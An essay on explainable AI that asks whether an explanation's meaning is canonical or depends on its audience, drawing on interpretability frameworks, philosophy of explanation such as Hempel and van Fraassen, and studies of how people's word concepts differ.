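# Whose Meaning Counts in an Explanation: Canonical and Audience-Relative Content as a Basis for Interpretability

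## What is the subjective meaning of an explanation?

In artificial intelligence, an explanation is an account that helps someone understand what a computer system did or how it works in general. It may be a sentence, a picture, a set of rules, or a simpler model that stands in for a complicated one. The need for explanations grew with machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data. The resulting models often predict well, but they consist of large arrays of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A doctor needs an explanation to justify a computer-aided diagnosis, and a bank employee needs one to tell a customer why the bank refused a loan. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop methods for producing these explanations.

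The explainer is the person or system that produces an explanation, and the explainee is the person or software agent that has to make sense of it. The explainee interprets the explanation by taking its sentence, picture or rule to mean something. Researchers often call an explanation interpretable when its explainee can do this easily. But two explainees can both do it easily and arrive at different meanings, and then it is unclear which of them, if either, has understood. The explanation may have a canonical meaning, a single one that holds for every explainee and makes some readings mistaken. Or its meaning may be audience-relative, which means that it varies with the explainee, and the standard for a correct reading may vary too.

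### Interpretability as a score

In *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (2020), Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues tied meaning to the explainee by definition. They objected that the XAI literature often used "interpretation" and "explanation" interchangeably. To distinguish the two, they borrowed from logic and from the study of multi-agent systems, which are populations of interacting agents.

Under one definition, an agent $A$, human or software, interprets an object $X$ by assigning it a subjective meaning according to $A$'s state of mind and background knowledge. $X$ is interpretable for $A$ if $A$ can find a meaning with little computational or cognitive effort. For example, road signs use symbols instead of text so that people grasp them quickly.

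A function $I_A(X)$ gives a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more easily $A$ interprets $X$. The number need not be measurable, since $A$'s mind may be closed to inspection, and Ciatto and colleagues use it only for ranking. Suppose a neural network and a decision tree (a chart of successive yes-or-no choices) learned the same task from the same examples and perform about equally well. One can draw both as graphs, but a person will probably find the tree easier to interpret because its nodes carry recognisable information, so $I_A(\text{tree}) > I_A(\text{network})$.

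In this framework, an explanation is a function $E$ that turns an object $X$ into a new object $X' = E(X)$, ideally such that $I_A(X') > I_A(X)$ for some agent $A$. When the object is a machine-learning model $M$, the explanation is a second model $M'$ that attempts the same task on the same kind of data. Two conditions separate good explanations from bad ones, and both apply to a chosen set of cases $Z$, which may be a single case or the whole range of inputs.

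The first condition concerns fidelity, that is, how closely the explanation matches the behaviour of the system it explains. $M'$ is *δ-admissible* in $Z$ if

$$\Delta f(M(Z), M'(Z)) < \delta,$$

where $\Delta f$ measures the difference in performance between the two models and $\delta$ is a small threshold. The second condition concerns ease. People never interpret a bare model; they interpret some representation of it, such as a diagram or a plot. Let $R$ be the representation of the original model and $R'$ a representation of the explanation. Then $M'$ is *ε-clear* for $A$ if some $R'$ exists for which

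$$I_A(R') - I_A(R) > \varepsilon.$$

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that sorts inpatients into high and low risk, and an analyst extracts a decision tree from it. The tree and the network classify 388 of 400 patients over 75 the same way. If $\Delta f$ is the share of disagreements, it is 12/400, or 0.03, so the tree is admissible at $\delta = 0.05$ but not at $\delta = 0.02$. If a ward doctor's score is 0.2 for the network's wiring diagram and 0.8 for the drawn tree, the gain of 0.6 makes the tree clear to her at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. An engineer who reads wiring diagrams all day might go from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3, so the same tree is not clear to him at that threshold.

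Ciatto and colleagues call explanation objective because producing a high-fidelity $M'$ does not depend on anyone's state of mind and others can in principle reproduce it. They consider interpretation subjective, as well as the effectiveness of an explanation, since clarity is relative to $A$.

ε-clarity needs a scale on which the distances between scores are meaningful, which is a stronger requirement than an ordering. If we replace each of the doctor's scores with its square root, the tree still ranks above the wiring diagram, but the gap falls from 0.6 to about 0.45, and the tree is no longer clear at 0.5. The framework's definition of a transparent model requires even more, because the score must be above an absolute level, $1 - \delta$. These requirements don't invalidate the framework, which is deliberately abstract, but they limit what anyone could conclude from such scores if they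 had them. For example, nothing in the definitions makes one person's 0.9 the same degree of ease as another's.

### Ease without content

Even if the scores are comparable, two people with the same score can hold opposite beliefs about a model. For example, two people might look at a heatmap, a picture that uses colour to mark which parts of an input mattered to the model. Both find it easy and score 0.9, but one takes red to mark the regions that mattered most, while the other takes it to mark the regions that mattered least. The framework's full description of their situation is $I_A = I_B = 0.9$, which leaves out this difference.

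Better scores would not help, because neither condition on a good explanation refers to what the explainee comes to believe. If a branch of the hospital's decision tree is relabeled from "frail" to "malnourished" and its rule stays the same, the tree sorts every patient as before, so it remains exactly as admissible. Both words are familiar, so a reader may well find the tree just as clear, but the doctor now orders a dietary assessment.

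Ciatto and colleagues deliberately leave out the content of interpretations, which they write "need not be formally defined any further". That is reasonable for ranking representations by ease. They also recognize that an $X'$ that suits the explainer may not suit the explainee, so they sketch a protocol of requests and responses. The explainee gives feedback and the explainer offers a finer-grained or completely reworked account, until the two reach mutual understanding or the exchange fails. The protocol may include agreement on a common taxonomy, which would be relevant to content. But the feedback depends on the explainee's own subjective interpretation, and someone who has effortlessly taken the wrong meaning has no reason to ask for another explanation.

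Later the same year, in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) adopted the definitions for a survey of explanation in symbolic AI, the branch that reasons with explicit rules and facts. They made the opposite choice about what to keep, setting aside the degrees of interpretability and describing interpretation as a mapping from a system's internal model $\mathcal{M}$ to $\mathcal{M}'$, the agent's own mental version of it. This gives the explainee's understanding a symbol but little more, because they add that $\mathcal{M}'$ may defy formal description when the agent is human, and they offer the whole scheme as an intuition, not a formal notion.

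An earlier paper, *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (Blandfort, Hees and Patton, 2018), takes the same idea further. It represents a way of interpreting as a function $f_b$ from inputs to meanings, where the "bearer" $b$ is the person, group or computer model whose perspective it is. For example, a bearer might be an annotator who marks tweets as sarcastic or not. Nobody can observe $f_b$ directly, so Blandfort and colleagues assume that an investigator has only a list of inputs and the outputs that each bearer gave. That is enough to compare two bearers, for instance by finding the tweets that one annotator calls aggressive and another does not. In this notation, the problem with the heatmap is that $I_A(X) = I_B(X)$ while $f_A(X) \neq f_B(X)$.

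The notation gives each bearer their own set of possible meanings, but comparing their meanings requires a common set. Giving annotators the same two labels doesn't guarantee one, because two people can choose the same label and mean different things by it. Comparing their labels then overstates how far they agree.

Older definitions also divide between ease and content. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects several. Some define interpretability as how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision, or how easily people can understand an explanation and reason with it. Another defines interpretation as mapping an abstract concept into a domain that a human can make sense of. Researchers using these two kinds of definition can both report success on "interpretability" without having tested the same thing.

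Palacio and colleagues treat meaning as content. They define interpretation as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)" and explanation as the process of describing facts about a model, such as its parameters or gradients, in a way that helps a human understand. They exclude software explainees, which Ciatto's definitions allow, and call it verification when a machine uses the description. They also add a "contract" on which meanings a reader may validly take from a description, something none of the scores can represent. Some of its clauses are arbitrary. For example, red could stand for high or low values, as long as the parties agree.

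When a contract specifies what the colours mean, the second reader has misread the heatmap. The heatmap then has something close to a canonical meaning. Palacio and colleagues go further toward canonical meaning, holding that fitting an interpretation to a particular explainee's mental model should speed up understanding without changing the interpretation's essence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, by contrast, held that the context of a question helps determine what counts as an explanation at all. A contract is easy to write for a colour scale, which has no meaning until someone assigns it one, but harder for most explanations, because they use words that already have several meanings.

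### "High risk because the patient is frail"

Suppose the hospital's system now gives its reasons in sentences, and the screen shows "high risk because the patient is frail" beside one name. The patient is 83. She has heart failure, diabetes, poor hearing and many other health problems, and she tires quickly, but she walks briskly, keeps active, has a firm grip and has lost no weight.

Her daughter reads the sentence and hears everyday weakness: her mother is unsteady and might fall.

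One of the clinicians uses the Fried phenotype, which counts patients as frail if they have at least three of five signs (unintended weight loss, exhaustion, weak grip, slow walking and low physical activity). This patient has one. The clinician takes the sentence to mean that she has at least three, and concludes that the system is wrong about her. A colleague uses the Rockwood index, the share of deficits a patient has from a list of symptoms, diseases and disabilities. The patient has 12 of the 40 on the list, an index of 0.30. If the colleague sets the cutoff for frailty at 0.25, the sentence is true of the patient, and it suggests a review of her many medicines more than a course of strength training.

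All three readers understood the sentence at once. Their scores for ease might all be 0.9.

The model's own variable may match none of them. Suppose its developers named the variable "frail" because its values agreed well with a box that nurses tick on admission, and nurses at this hospital mostly tick that box for patients who arrived by ambulance. The variable could then respond to how patients arrived. It would still help predict risk, and its name would still look sensible on the screen.

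At least four things, then, compete for the title of what the explanation means.

| Kind of content | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended meaning | What the explainer wanted the explanation to convey | Whatever the developers had in mind when they chose the word "frail" |
| Public meaning | What the words mean in the shared language or in an expert definition, whatever any one person has in mind | The dictionary sense, the Fried phenotype or the Rockwood index |
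| Received meaning | What a particular explainee takes the explanation to say | Weakness; three signs out of five; a large share of deficits |
| Tracked property | What the system's internal variable in fact responds to and influences | Perhaps arrival by ambulance |

Ciatto's subjective meaning is the received meaning. The public meaning, which people use to settle disputes, does not settle this one because medicine uses two definitions and ordinary English adds a third sense.

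Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, distinguishes sense-giving, in which someone assigns meaning to information in order to convey it, from sense-reading, in which someone interprets what they receive. The terms reached XAI through research on knowledge management, but they go back at least to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *Sense-Giving and Sense-Reading* (1967) treated both as acts of tacit knowing that are informal but have a definite structure. Zhong accepts that two people may take different meanings from the same display, and that a recipient's interpretation may differ from what the analyst intended. Whether a recipient has understood must therefore be checked by observation.

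In this scheme, the analyst reads the system and words an account of it, and the recipient then reads the account. In the hospital case, the developers could make the first mistake by taking a variable for frailty and naming it accordingly. If they did, but meant exactly the Fried phenotype and the first clinician understood exactly that, the intended and received meanings would coincide and both would be wrong about the variable. Zhong still defines the interpretability of an explanation as the degree to which a recipient can understand it in context, so the scheme identifies where meanings can diverge but gives no way to tell which reading is successful.

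The most useful distinction for the tracked property comes from *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, by Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues. The paper divides an explanation into evidence, which is any objective information drawn from the model and has no meaning of its own, and an interpretation, which is a function that gives the evidence a meaning. An interpretation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model does with the evidence. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it agrees with the user's understanding of how the model works. Faithfulness and plausibility can each occur without the other. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the dangerous case, because it persuades people that the model follows a rationale it does not follow.

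Attention weights are an example from practice. Many language models compute these numbers to set how much each piece of the input contributes at a given step, and researchers widely read a large weight as a sign that the corresponding word was important to the output. Rizzo and colleagues say that later research disproved this reading, while Palacio and colleagues, more cautiously, call the link contested. In either case, the weights were visible, but readers supplied their meaning. The word "frail" is likewise a meaning that readers supply for the hospital's variable. It would be safe to use only if there were concept alignment, a match between a machine's variables and an explainee's concepts that lets the explainee's names carry over without a change of meaning.

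High fidelity does not rule out the error either. In the earlier example, the decision tree agreed with the network on 388 of 400 patients, and it would have done so whatever the variable was called, because fidelity as Ciatto's framework measures it compares only the two models' outputs. To find out whether "frail" is the right name for a variable, someone has to check what the variable responds to, for instance by comparing its values for robust patients who came in by ambulance and frail patients who walked in.

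Asking whether an explanation is interpretable therefore combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is what a given explainee understood, which can be tested by seeing how they use the explanation, such as which other patients the daughter and each clinician would call frail. The second is whether the understanding is shared, which requires comparing explainees with each other or with the explainer on something finer than the word they all repeat. The third is whether the understanding is correct. Agreement cannot answer that, since two clinicians trained on the same definition will agree with each other however the variable behaves. The received meaning has to be scored against a target meaning, and the first clinician would get a different score against each of the intended meaning, the public meaning and the tracked property.

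## Does the audience decide what counts as an explanation?

An explainee can misread an explanation only if something besides their own reading sets the standard for what it means. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how far an explanation depends on its audience, but most of that debate concerns which information an explainer should give, not what that information means. Someone can accept that the right information to give varies with the audience and still hold that any given piece of information means the same to everyone.

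*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs. The passenger wants to know that the manoeuvre was meant to save a life, and a court wants the rules behind the decision to assign responsibility for the damage. Each would find the others' explanations useless. But nothing in the case makes an explanation's meaning depend on who reads it. A passenger with the training to read the developer's report would learn the same thing from it as the developer did.

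Suppose the developer and a lawyer have the same information and both read the sentence "The braking module was responsible for the damage." The developer takes it to mean that a fault in the module caused the damage, and the lawyer takes it to mean that the module's manufacturer must pay. In the notation of Blandfort and colleagues, where $f_A(X)$ is the meaning that $A$ gives to $X$, their readings are a case of $f_A(X) \neq f_B(X)$. The crash report is only a case of $X_A \neq X_B$, where $X_A$ is the explanation that suits $A$, and neither inequality implies the other.

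### Explanations that need no audience

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Carl Hempel acknowledged that explaining something to a person means making it intelligible to that person, so the same account may enlighten one listener and leave another puzzled. He called this the pragmatic sense of "explanation" and set it aside in favour of a non-pragmatic one. He compared the non-pragmatic sense to the concept of mathematical proof, which logicians can define without mentioning students, even though a proof may baffle a student.

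In Hempel's best-known model, an explanation is a valid argument whose premises are true and include at least one law of nature, and whose conclusion is the fact being explained. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a table. The law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, together with the fact that someone brought a magnet close, explains the movement even if the listener has never heard the word "ferrous".

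Erasmus and his co-authors defend the same separation for neural networks. If we replace one law in an explanation with several laws that jointly entail it, the argument becomes harder to understand, but its conclusion still follows. They infer that complexity makes a network harder to understand without making it less explainable. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this distinction rather stipulative, since computer scientists who work on interpretability don't usually already have an explanation that they want to simplify. They also note that many philosophers have given up Hempel's view of understanding as a mere psychological by-product of explanation.

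Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, argued that the audience affects how explanatory a statement is but does not decide which facts explain an event. He imagined an ideal explanatory text, a complete account of everything an event is due to, including the laws, causes and mechanisms. Nobody could write out such a text for any interesting event. The explanations people offer give information about some part of it, and a statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces someone's uncertainty about what the text contains.

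The ideal text for the car crash would include the camera images, the software, the training data and the engineers' decisions. The developer and the court need different extracts from it. A poorly chosen extract could bore or confuse them, but it couldn't change what the ideal text contains.

### Van Fraassen's why-questions

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, gave context a larger role. For him an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same interrogative sentence can express many different why-questions. He identifies each question with three things:

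$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P_k$ is the fact the questioner asks about. The contrast class $X$ contains the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation $R$ specifies what sort of reason the questioner wants. The question's wording usually reveals the topic, while context supplies the contrast class and the relevance relation.

To see what the contrast class does, suppose a bank's model gives an applicant one point for every €1,000 of monthly income, then subtracts two for each missed payment and one for every €10,000 requested. It approves any application that scores zero or more. Ana earns €3,000 a month, has missed one payment and asks for €30,000. She scores $3 - 2 - 3 = -2$, so the model rejects her application. Ben has the same income and asks for the same amount but has never missed a payment, so he scores 0 and gets the loan. Ana then applies for €10,000, scores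 $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$ and is approved.

The right explanation of why the model refused Ana's first application depends on which application it is compared with. If it is compared with Ben's, the explanation is her missed payment, since the two applications differ in nothing else. If it is compared with her own second application, the explanation is the amount, because the missed payment counted equally against both. Neither explanation works for the other comparison, even though the model hasn't changed.

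Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a story about a tower whose shadow falls across a terrace. The tower's owner explains the shadow's length by the tower's height, the path of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. A housemaid later says that he chose the height so that the shadow would cover the terrace at every sunset. The height explains the shadow if the questioner wants physical causes, but the intended shadow explains the height if the questioner wants motives.

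A direct answer to the question then consists of the claims that the topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that some further proposition $A$ is true. $A$ must bear the relation $R$ to the topic and its contrast class. The word "because" only signals that $A$ answers the question, without adding any deeper connection.

Van Fraassen treats the quality of an answer separately, and with less confidence. Let $K$ be the theory and information that people accept in the context. One test is how probable the answer $A$ is, given $K$. Another is how far $A$ favours the topic over its alternatives, judged from a part of $K$ that leaves out the fact to be explained. Answers are also compared with each other. One university admitted women at a lower rate than men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate, because women tended to apply to departments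 with lower admission rates. If Janet was rejected, "she applied to history" is a better answer than "she is a woman", because once we know her department, her sex is irrelevant to her chance of admission.

### Could anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that this theory lets almost anything explain almost anything. They wrote that the relevance of an answer "depends solely on the relevance relation" (quoted in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, 1993), and they found no restriction on what that relation could be. For instance, suppose we want to explain Ana's refusal by the unrelated truth that Vancouver is in Canada. We can define $R$ as a relation that holds only between the statement about Vancouver and the pair of her refusal and its contrast class. "Because Vancouver is in Canada" then meets every condition on a direct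 answer, and no other proposition does.

An obvious reply is that Vancouver's location is a terrible answer because it does nothing to favour Ana's refusal over the alternatives. Van Fraassen expects us to reject such answers when we evaluate them. He even allows witches' spells to count as relevant to a question before anyone evaluates them as answers.

However, evaluation relies on $K$, which depends on the questioner and audience. If they all accept astrology, a statement about the planets may imply the topic and rule out its alternatives, and so score as high as possible for favouring the topic. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen must either let anything count as an explanation or add constraints strong enough to prevent this. They argue that adding such constraints would commit him to a claim he denies, that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting the observable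 phenomena.

Van Fraassen starts to answer this question in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*. He calls the word "explains" radically context-dependent, but he also makes empirical adequacy a precondition of explanation. A theory must be right about what people can observe before they may claim that it explains anything. This excludes an astrology whose predictions fail, however many people believe it. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) defends van Fraassen, arguing that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context. Salmon favoured Railton's ideal text, in which objective relations of relevance determine the contents and context only picks out a part.

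The requirement of empirical adequacy and the ideal text both limit the trivial cases by fixing something that the audience doesn't get to decide. I would need a different kind of argument to show that this limit has to be a causal relation, but it seems that "explanation" can't exclude anything without some limit on relevance.

### Explaining as an act

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein held that people explain something when they answer a question about it with the intention of making it understandable to someone. The philosopher Nickel calls him a notable exception because he analysed explanation through a distinctive kind of speech act that can't be reduced to expressing a distinctive kind of information. A doctor who says "You stopped taking your tablets" may be explaining a relapse or reproaching the patient, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

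For Achinstein, the explainer's intention makes something an explanation, so an attempt that leaves the listener baffled can still be one. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, contrast this view with theories that define explanation by its effect on the listener. From Achinstein's theory they derive a score that does not depend on how any particular reader takes the text. Their software estimates how well a text answers a standard range of questions (why, how, what for, what if and so on) about each important aspect of its subject. They tested it on healthcare and finance systems with more than 190 participants, and report that the scores rose and fell with explainability as they expected.

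In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) developed an account of explanation for medical AI that makes explainability depend on the audience. They treat explanation as an act of communication that aims at understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw relevant inferences. They define a system as explainable to an audience in a given conversation to the extent that an explainer can convey information that enables the audience to draw the inferences needed for the purposes at issue.

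Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. The model was right in 88% of cases on outside data, and its developers called it interpretable because it is a linear function of nine familiar clinical and brain-scan features. Nyrup and Robinson reply that nobody can assess such a claim without knowing who needs to understand the model and what for. The model is highly explainable to researchers who want to compare it with earlier brain studies, because they can do so easily. That does not establish that it is equally explainable to a physician deciding on treatment.

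These purposes come from the people discussing whether the system is explainable, not from the audience's wishes. Those people may disagree about what patients or doctors *should* be able to do. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* announces a 2026 revision of the framework, which describes explanation as a goal-directed, situated activity.

Nyrup and Robinson accept a mild form of Kitcher and Salmon's conclusion. Suppose a patient's relatives ask why a model predicts that the patient will not wake from a coma, and the only purpose of answering is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. If they believe in astrology, facts about the stars could be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson answer that accuracy is nearly always a purpose too, and that giving relatives only a comforting story may be manipulative. Critics can still object that truth should not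 be optional. But even in this extreme case, the relatives' needs affect only whether the astrological story is useful, not whether it is true of the model.

Meaning enters their framework through semantic mapping, the ability to relate information about a model to one's other knowledge of the world. In their example, a system predicts congestion at a road junction from activity in a certain group of camera pixels. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, a traffic engineer can follow the rule but can't connect it with anything she knows about traffic. If they show the turn-off onto a main road to the junction, she can make that connection and work out that roadworks might make the prediction unreliable. Her ability to do this depends on what she knows, but what the pixels show doesn't, so she could still misread them by mistaking a car park for the turn-off.

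### The interpreter's concepts and purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a similar division, starting from a neural network's internals. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the causal processes that produce a neural network's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network is relative to its interpreter in two ways.

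Interpretation is theory-laden, because it depends on the interpreter's concepts, prior beliefs and sense of what is easy to follow. Even methods that seem to rely only on the data rest on assumptions. For example, researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a network's internal activity into separate concepts. This assumes that the network represents concepts linearly and that few are active at once.

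The best explanation is also value-laden, because it depends on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system requires more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. How to measure precision also depends on the interpreter's purpose.

Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network has an explanation of its own, the "ur-explanation", which consists of the computations over learned representations that lead from input to output. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts, $s_i$ at each layer $i$, match the network's actual activations $x_i$. This is stricter than requiring the outputs to match, since two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. It also does not depend on the reader. But as with the hospital's decision tree, renaming a variable does not change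 how close the match is, so faithfulness in this sense does not determine what the words mean either.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes a middle position, distinguishing mostly harmless context dependence from a radical kind. It is harmless for context to settle what someone is asking, including the contrast and the part of the system they are asking about. The dependence becomes radical when context also dictates what may count as an answer. Suppose Ana asks which small changes would have got her the €30,000 loan. Either having no missed payment or having an income of €5,000 would have been enough. The model's decision rule determines that answer, even though Ana's interests determine the question.

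Räz thinks that an explanation must rest on facts and that people must be able to grasp it, at least with training or guidance, but that these two requirements conflict. A complete history of a model's output would be factual but too large to grasp, so explainers simplify, which can distort the facts. Experts and laypeople may therefore need different explanations even when they ask the same question. A simplified explanation may mislead a layperson if nobody says what it leaves out, but listing every omission may cause the overload that simplifying was supposed to prevent.

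### From selection to meaning

All this gives very little reason to think that meaning depends on the audience. Ana needs to hear about her missed payment in one conversation and about the amount in another, but "Ana missed a payment" makes the same claim in both. Likewise, telling one reader more about falls and another more about medicines does not determine what "frail" means on the hospital's screen.

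Van Fraassen's theory does let context affect content at one point. Consider the sentence "The model refused Ana because she missed a payment." It implies that the model did not refuse Ben if the contrast is with him, but implies nothing about him if the contrast is with approving Ana's application. The same words therefore express different propositions in different conversations, much as "I am happy now" does when different people say it. But the meaning is relative to the conversation, not to each listener, so someone who joins halfway through and assumes the wrong contrast has misunderstood. Theories of communication such as Paul Grice's deal with how speakers and listeners settle which contrast is meant.

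Selection can also *cause* people to arrive at different meanings, because readers fill the gaps in a sketch from what they already know. A doctor and a patient will fill them differently, which is a good reason to check what each understood. The difference doesn't settle whether both readings are correct.

The stronger conclusion that an explanation's meaning depends on its audience would need an extra premise about meaning. One such premise is that an explanation's meaning for someone consists of the inferences that person draws from it. People with different purposes and background knowledge draw different inferences, so the explanation would mean different things to them. Nyrup and Robinson's account does not supply this premise, because it uses inferences to define understanding, and a person can understand more or less of a sentence whose meaning stays the same. The argument would need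 a theory of meaning to support the premise, and evidence that people interpret the same words differently.

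## How far do people differ in what they mean by the same words?

English speakers agree about most of what common words apply to, so differences in meaning are hard to notice in ordinary conversation. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for these differences with questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They recruited 1,799 paid online participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant compared one target word, such as "finch", with all 36 pairs of the other nine names in that domain. Participants answered every question twice, and each time they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

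### Counting concepts of a finch

Participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not answering at random. Marti and colleagues then grouped people who gave similar sets of answers and counted each group as having a different concept. They inferred the number of groups from the answers, using a statistical model that favours few groups and adds another only if this predicts people's answers well enough to justify the extra complexity.

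The model's settings imply how different two people must be before it separates them. Take two people on their own who give different answers to $m$ of the 36 questions. The odds that they share a concept are

$$1.758^{\,36-m} \times 0.2424^{\,m}.$$

If two people answer ten of the comparisons differently, the odds are about 1.6 to 1 that they share a concept, but at eleven the odds are about 4.4 to 1 that they don't. People changed 12% of their own answers, so inconsistency alone would produce about four differences. In this study, two people have "different concepts of a finch" roughly when they disagree on eleven or more comparisons, although the threshold shifts when the model compares larger groups.

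With about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 concepts for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues also estimated the number of concepts in the whole population, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. These estimates go up to about 50 per word, and the figure in the paper's abstract is at least ten to thirty variants for common nouns.

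These estimates depend heavily on the smallest groups. In its basic form, the ecologists' method adds roughly $f_1^2/2f_2$ to the number of groups observed, where $f_1$ is the number of groups with one member and $f_2$ the number with two. For a sample of ten groups, the estimate is 14 if four groups have one member and two have two, but 28 if six have one member and one has two. A few careless participants who resemble nobody else could therefore raise the estimate considerably.

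The probability that two randomly chosen people belong to the same group is more robust, because it depends mainly on the large groups. It ranged from about 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

Marti and colleagues also report an average reliability between people of 50%, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), which uses their human results as a baseline for language models, repeats this conclusion. But 50% can't be the rate at which people's answers matched. On a question with two options, an even split gives a matching rate of 50%, and any other split gives a higher one (a 90–10 split gives 82%). An average of 50% would require nearly every question to divide people evenly, yet on some questions almost everyone agreed, so the figure probably measures something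 else.

People were poor at predicting how many others would agree with them. They expected about two thirds of others to give the same answer as they did, almost regardless of how many really did, and raised their estimates only when true agreement was above about 80%. They expected most others to agree even when almost nobody else gave their answer. Some of those answers were probably slips, since a person who clicks the wrong animal will predict agreement with the one they meant to click. But slips would not explain why the estimates changed so little over most of the range. If people make the same mistake when they read an explanation, they have little reason to check whether others read it as they do.

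In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people yes-or-no questions, such as "Is a finch smart?", on 105 features of two animals or two politicians. The model estimated 6 to 11 concepts per animal and 6 to 16 per politician, close to the first result. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The psychologist Susan Gelman told Scientific American in *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that people still share something, since no one confuses penguins with albatrosses.

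### Habits of comparison

A follow-up suggests that part of the variation has little to do with any particular word. In *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, Duan and Lupyan (2023) had 54 people make 150 comparisons that set an animal's biological class against other connections, such as habitat. Most people relied strongly on biological class, but some relied on it far less.

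In their next experiment, with 80 people, those who preferred to group animals by class also tended to group artefacts by category, for example by putting a train closer to a motorcycle than to a platform. The correlation was moderate ($r = 0.33$). People with this preference have a general habit of comparing things by kind, but they may still agree with others about which things are trains.

The habit may still affect communication. Duan and Lupyan had 48 people write three clues for each of 20 words, and 154 others guess the words from the clues. Pairs with similar habits did slightly better, but the confidence interval reached zero, and the advantage appeared only when both players relied fairly heavily on category. The guessers couldn't ask questions, whereas partners in conversation can correct misunderstandings and build shared terms.

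### Abstract words

Explanations often use words more abstract than "finch", such as "risk". Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, measured how consistently 20 adults represented 90 words, using ratings of how the words relate in meaning and scans of the brain activity each word evoked. On both measures, people differed more over more abstract words. The amount of sensory or language experience associated with a word partly explained how much they differed. Twenty people are too few to show how much the population varies, but the comparison between words is better supported because it also draws on 90 words.

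*Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models* (Johns, 2024) used far more language from each person. It built a separate model of word meanings for each of 500 Reddit users, from between 3.8 and 32.3 million words of that user's writing. It found significant differences between users, and concreteness again explained part of them. But models of this kind infer a word's meaning from the words around it. If one user writes about dog shows and another about dog bites, their models will represent "dog" differently even if both users would apply the word to exactly the same animals.

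Ambiguity can also look like a difference in concepts. Duan and Lupyan mention a study of the word "pressure" in which 35% of people favoured physical senses, such as a force pushing on something. The other 65% accepted those too, but gave much stronger support to social senses, such as manipulating someone's actions. *Beyond concreteness* finds the same problem in ratings of how concrete "game" and "side" are, since raters may have different senses in mind. Two people can know both senses of "pressure" equally well and choose different ones when they see the word alone, even though they would choose the same one in "tyre pressure".

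### Readings of the same machine explanation

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Both groups watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in ordinary language, and another only stated each action ("I will move right"). The third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of the future reward each possible action would bring (Q-values).

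Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how understandable and how intelligent they seemed. The students and the online workers did not differ significantly in how they ranked the robot that gave reasons, which came first overall. The odds of ranking the robot that gave numbers higher were about 2.15 times as great among the students as among the online workers. For the robot that made plain statements, the odds were about twice as great among the online workers. The students found the plain statements more understandable than the numbers, but they judged the robot that gave numbers more intelligent than the one that made plain statements.

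Their written comments help explain this. Many students expected the numbers to help with debugging, although Q-values do not show why the program rates one action above another. Few worked out that each number stood for an action and that the robot took the action with the highest number. Some of the online workers thought the robot intelligent because they could not understand its output. They valued the plain statements as confirmation that the robot was working properly.

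Most of these differences are in what people concluded from the commentary rather than in what they took it to say. Nobody seems to have misread "I will move right". Some workers treated it as a sign of stable performance and one student complained that it explained nothing, but they could all have understood the sentence the same way. The numbers are more likely to have meant different things to different people, since a reader could take them for estimates of reward or have no idea what they stood for. But Ehsan and colleagues collected rankings and reasons, and did not test every participant on what the numbers meant. The groups were similar in age and education, but the researchers recruited them differently, so knowledge of AI may not explain the whole contrast.

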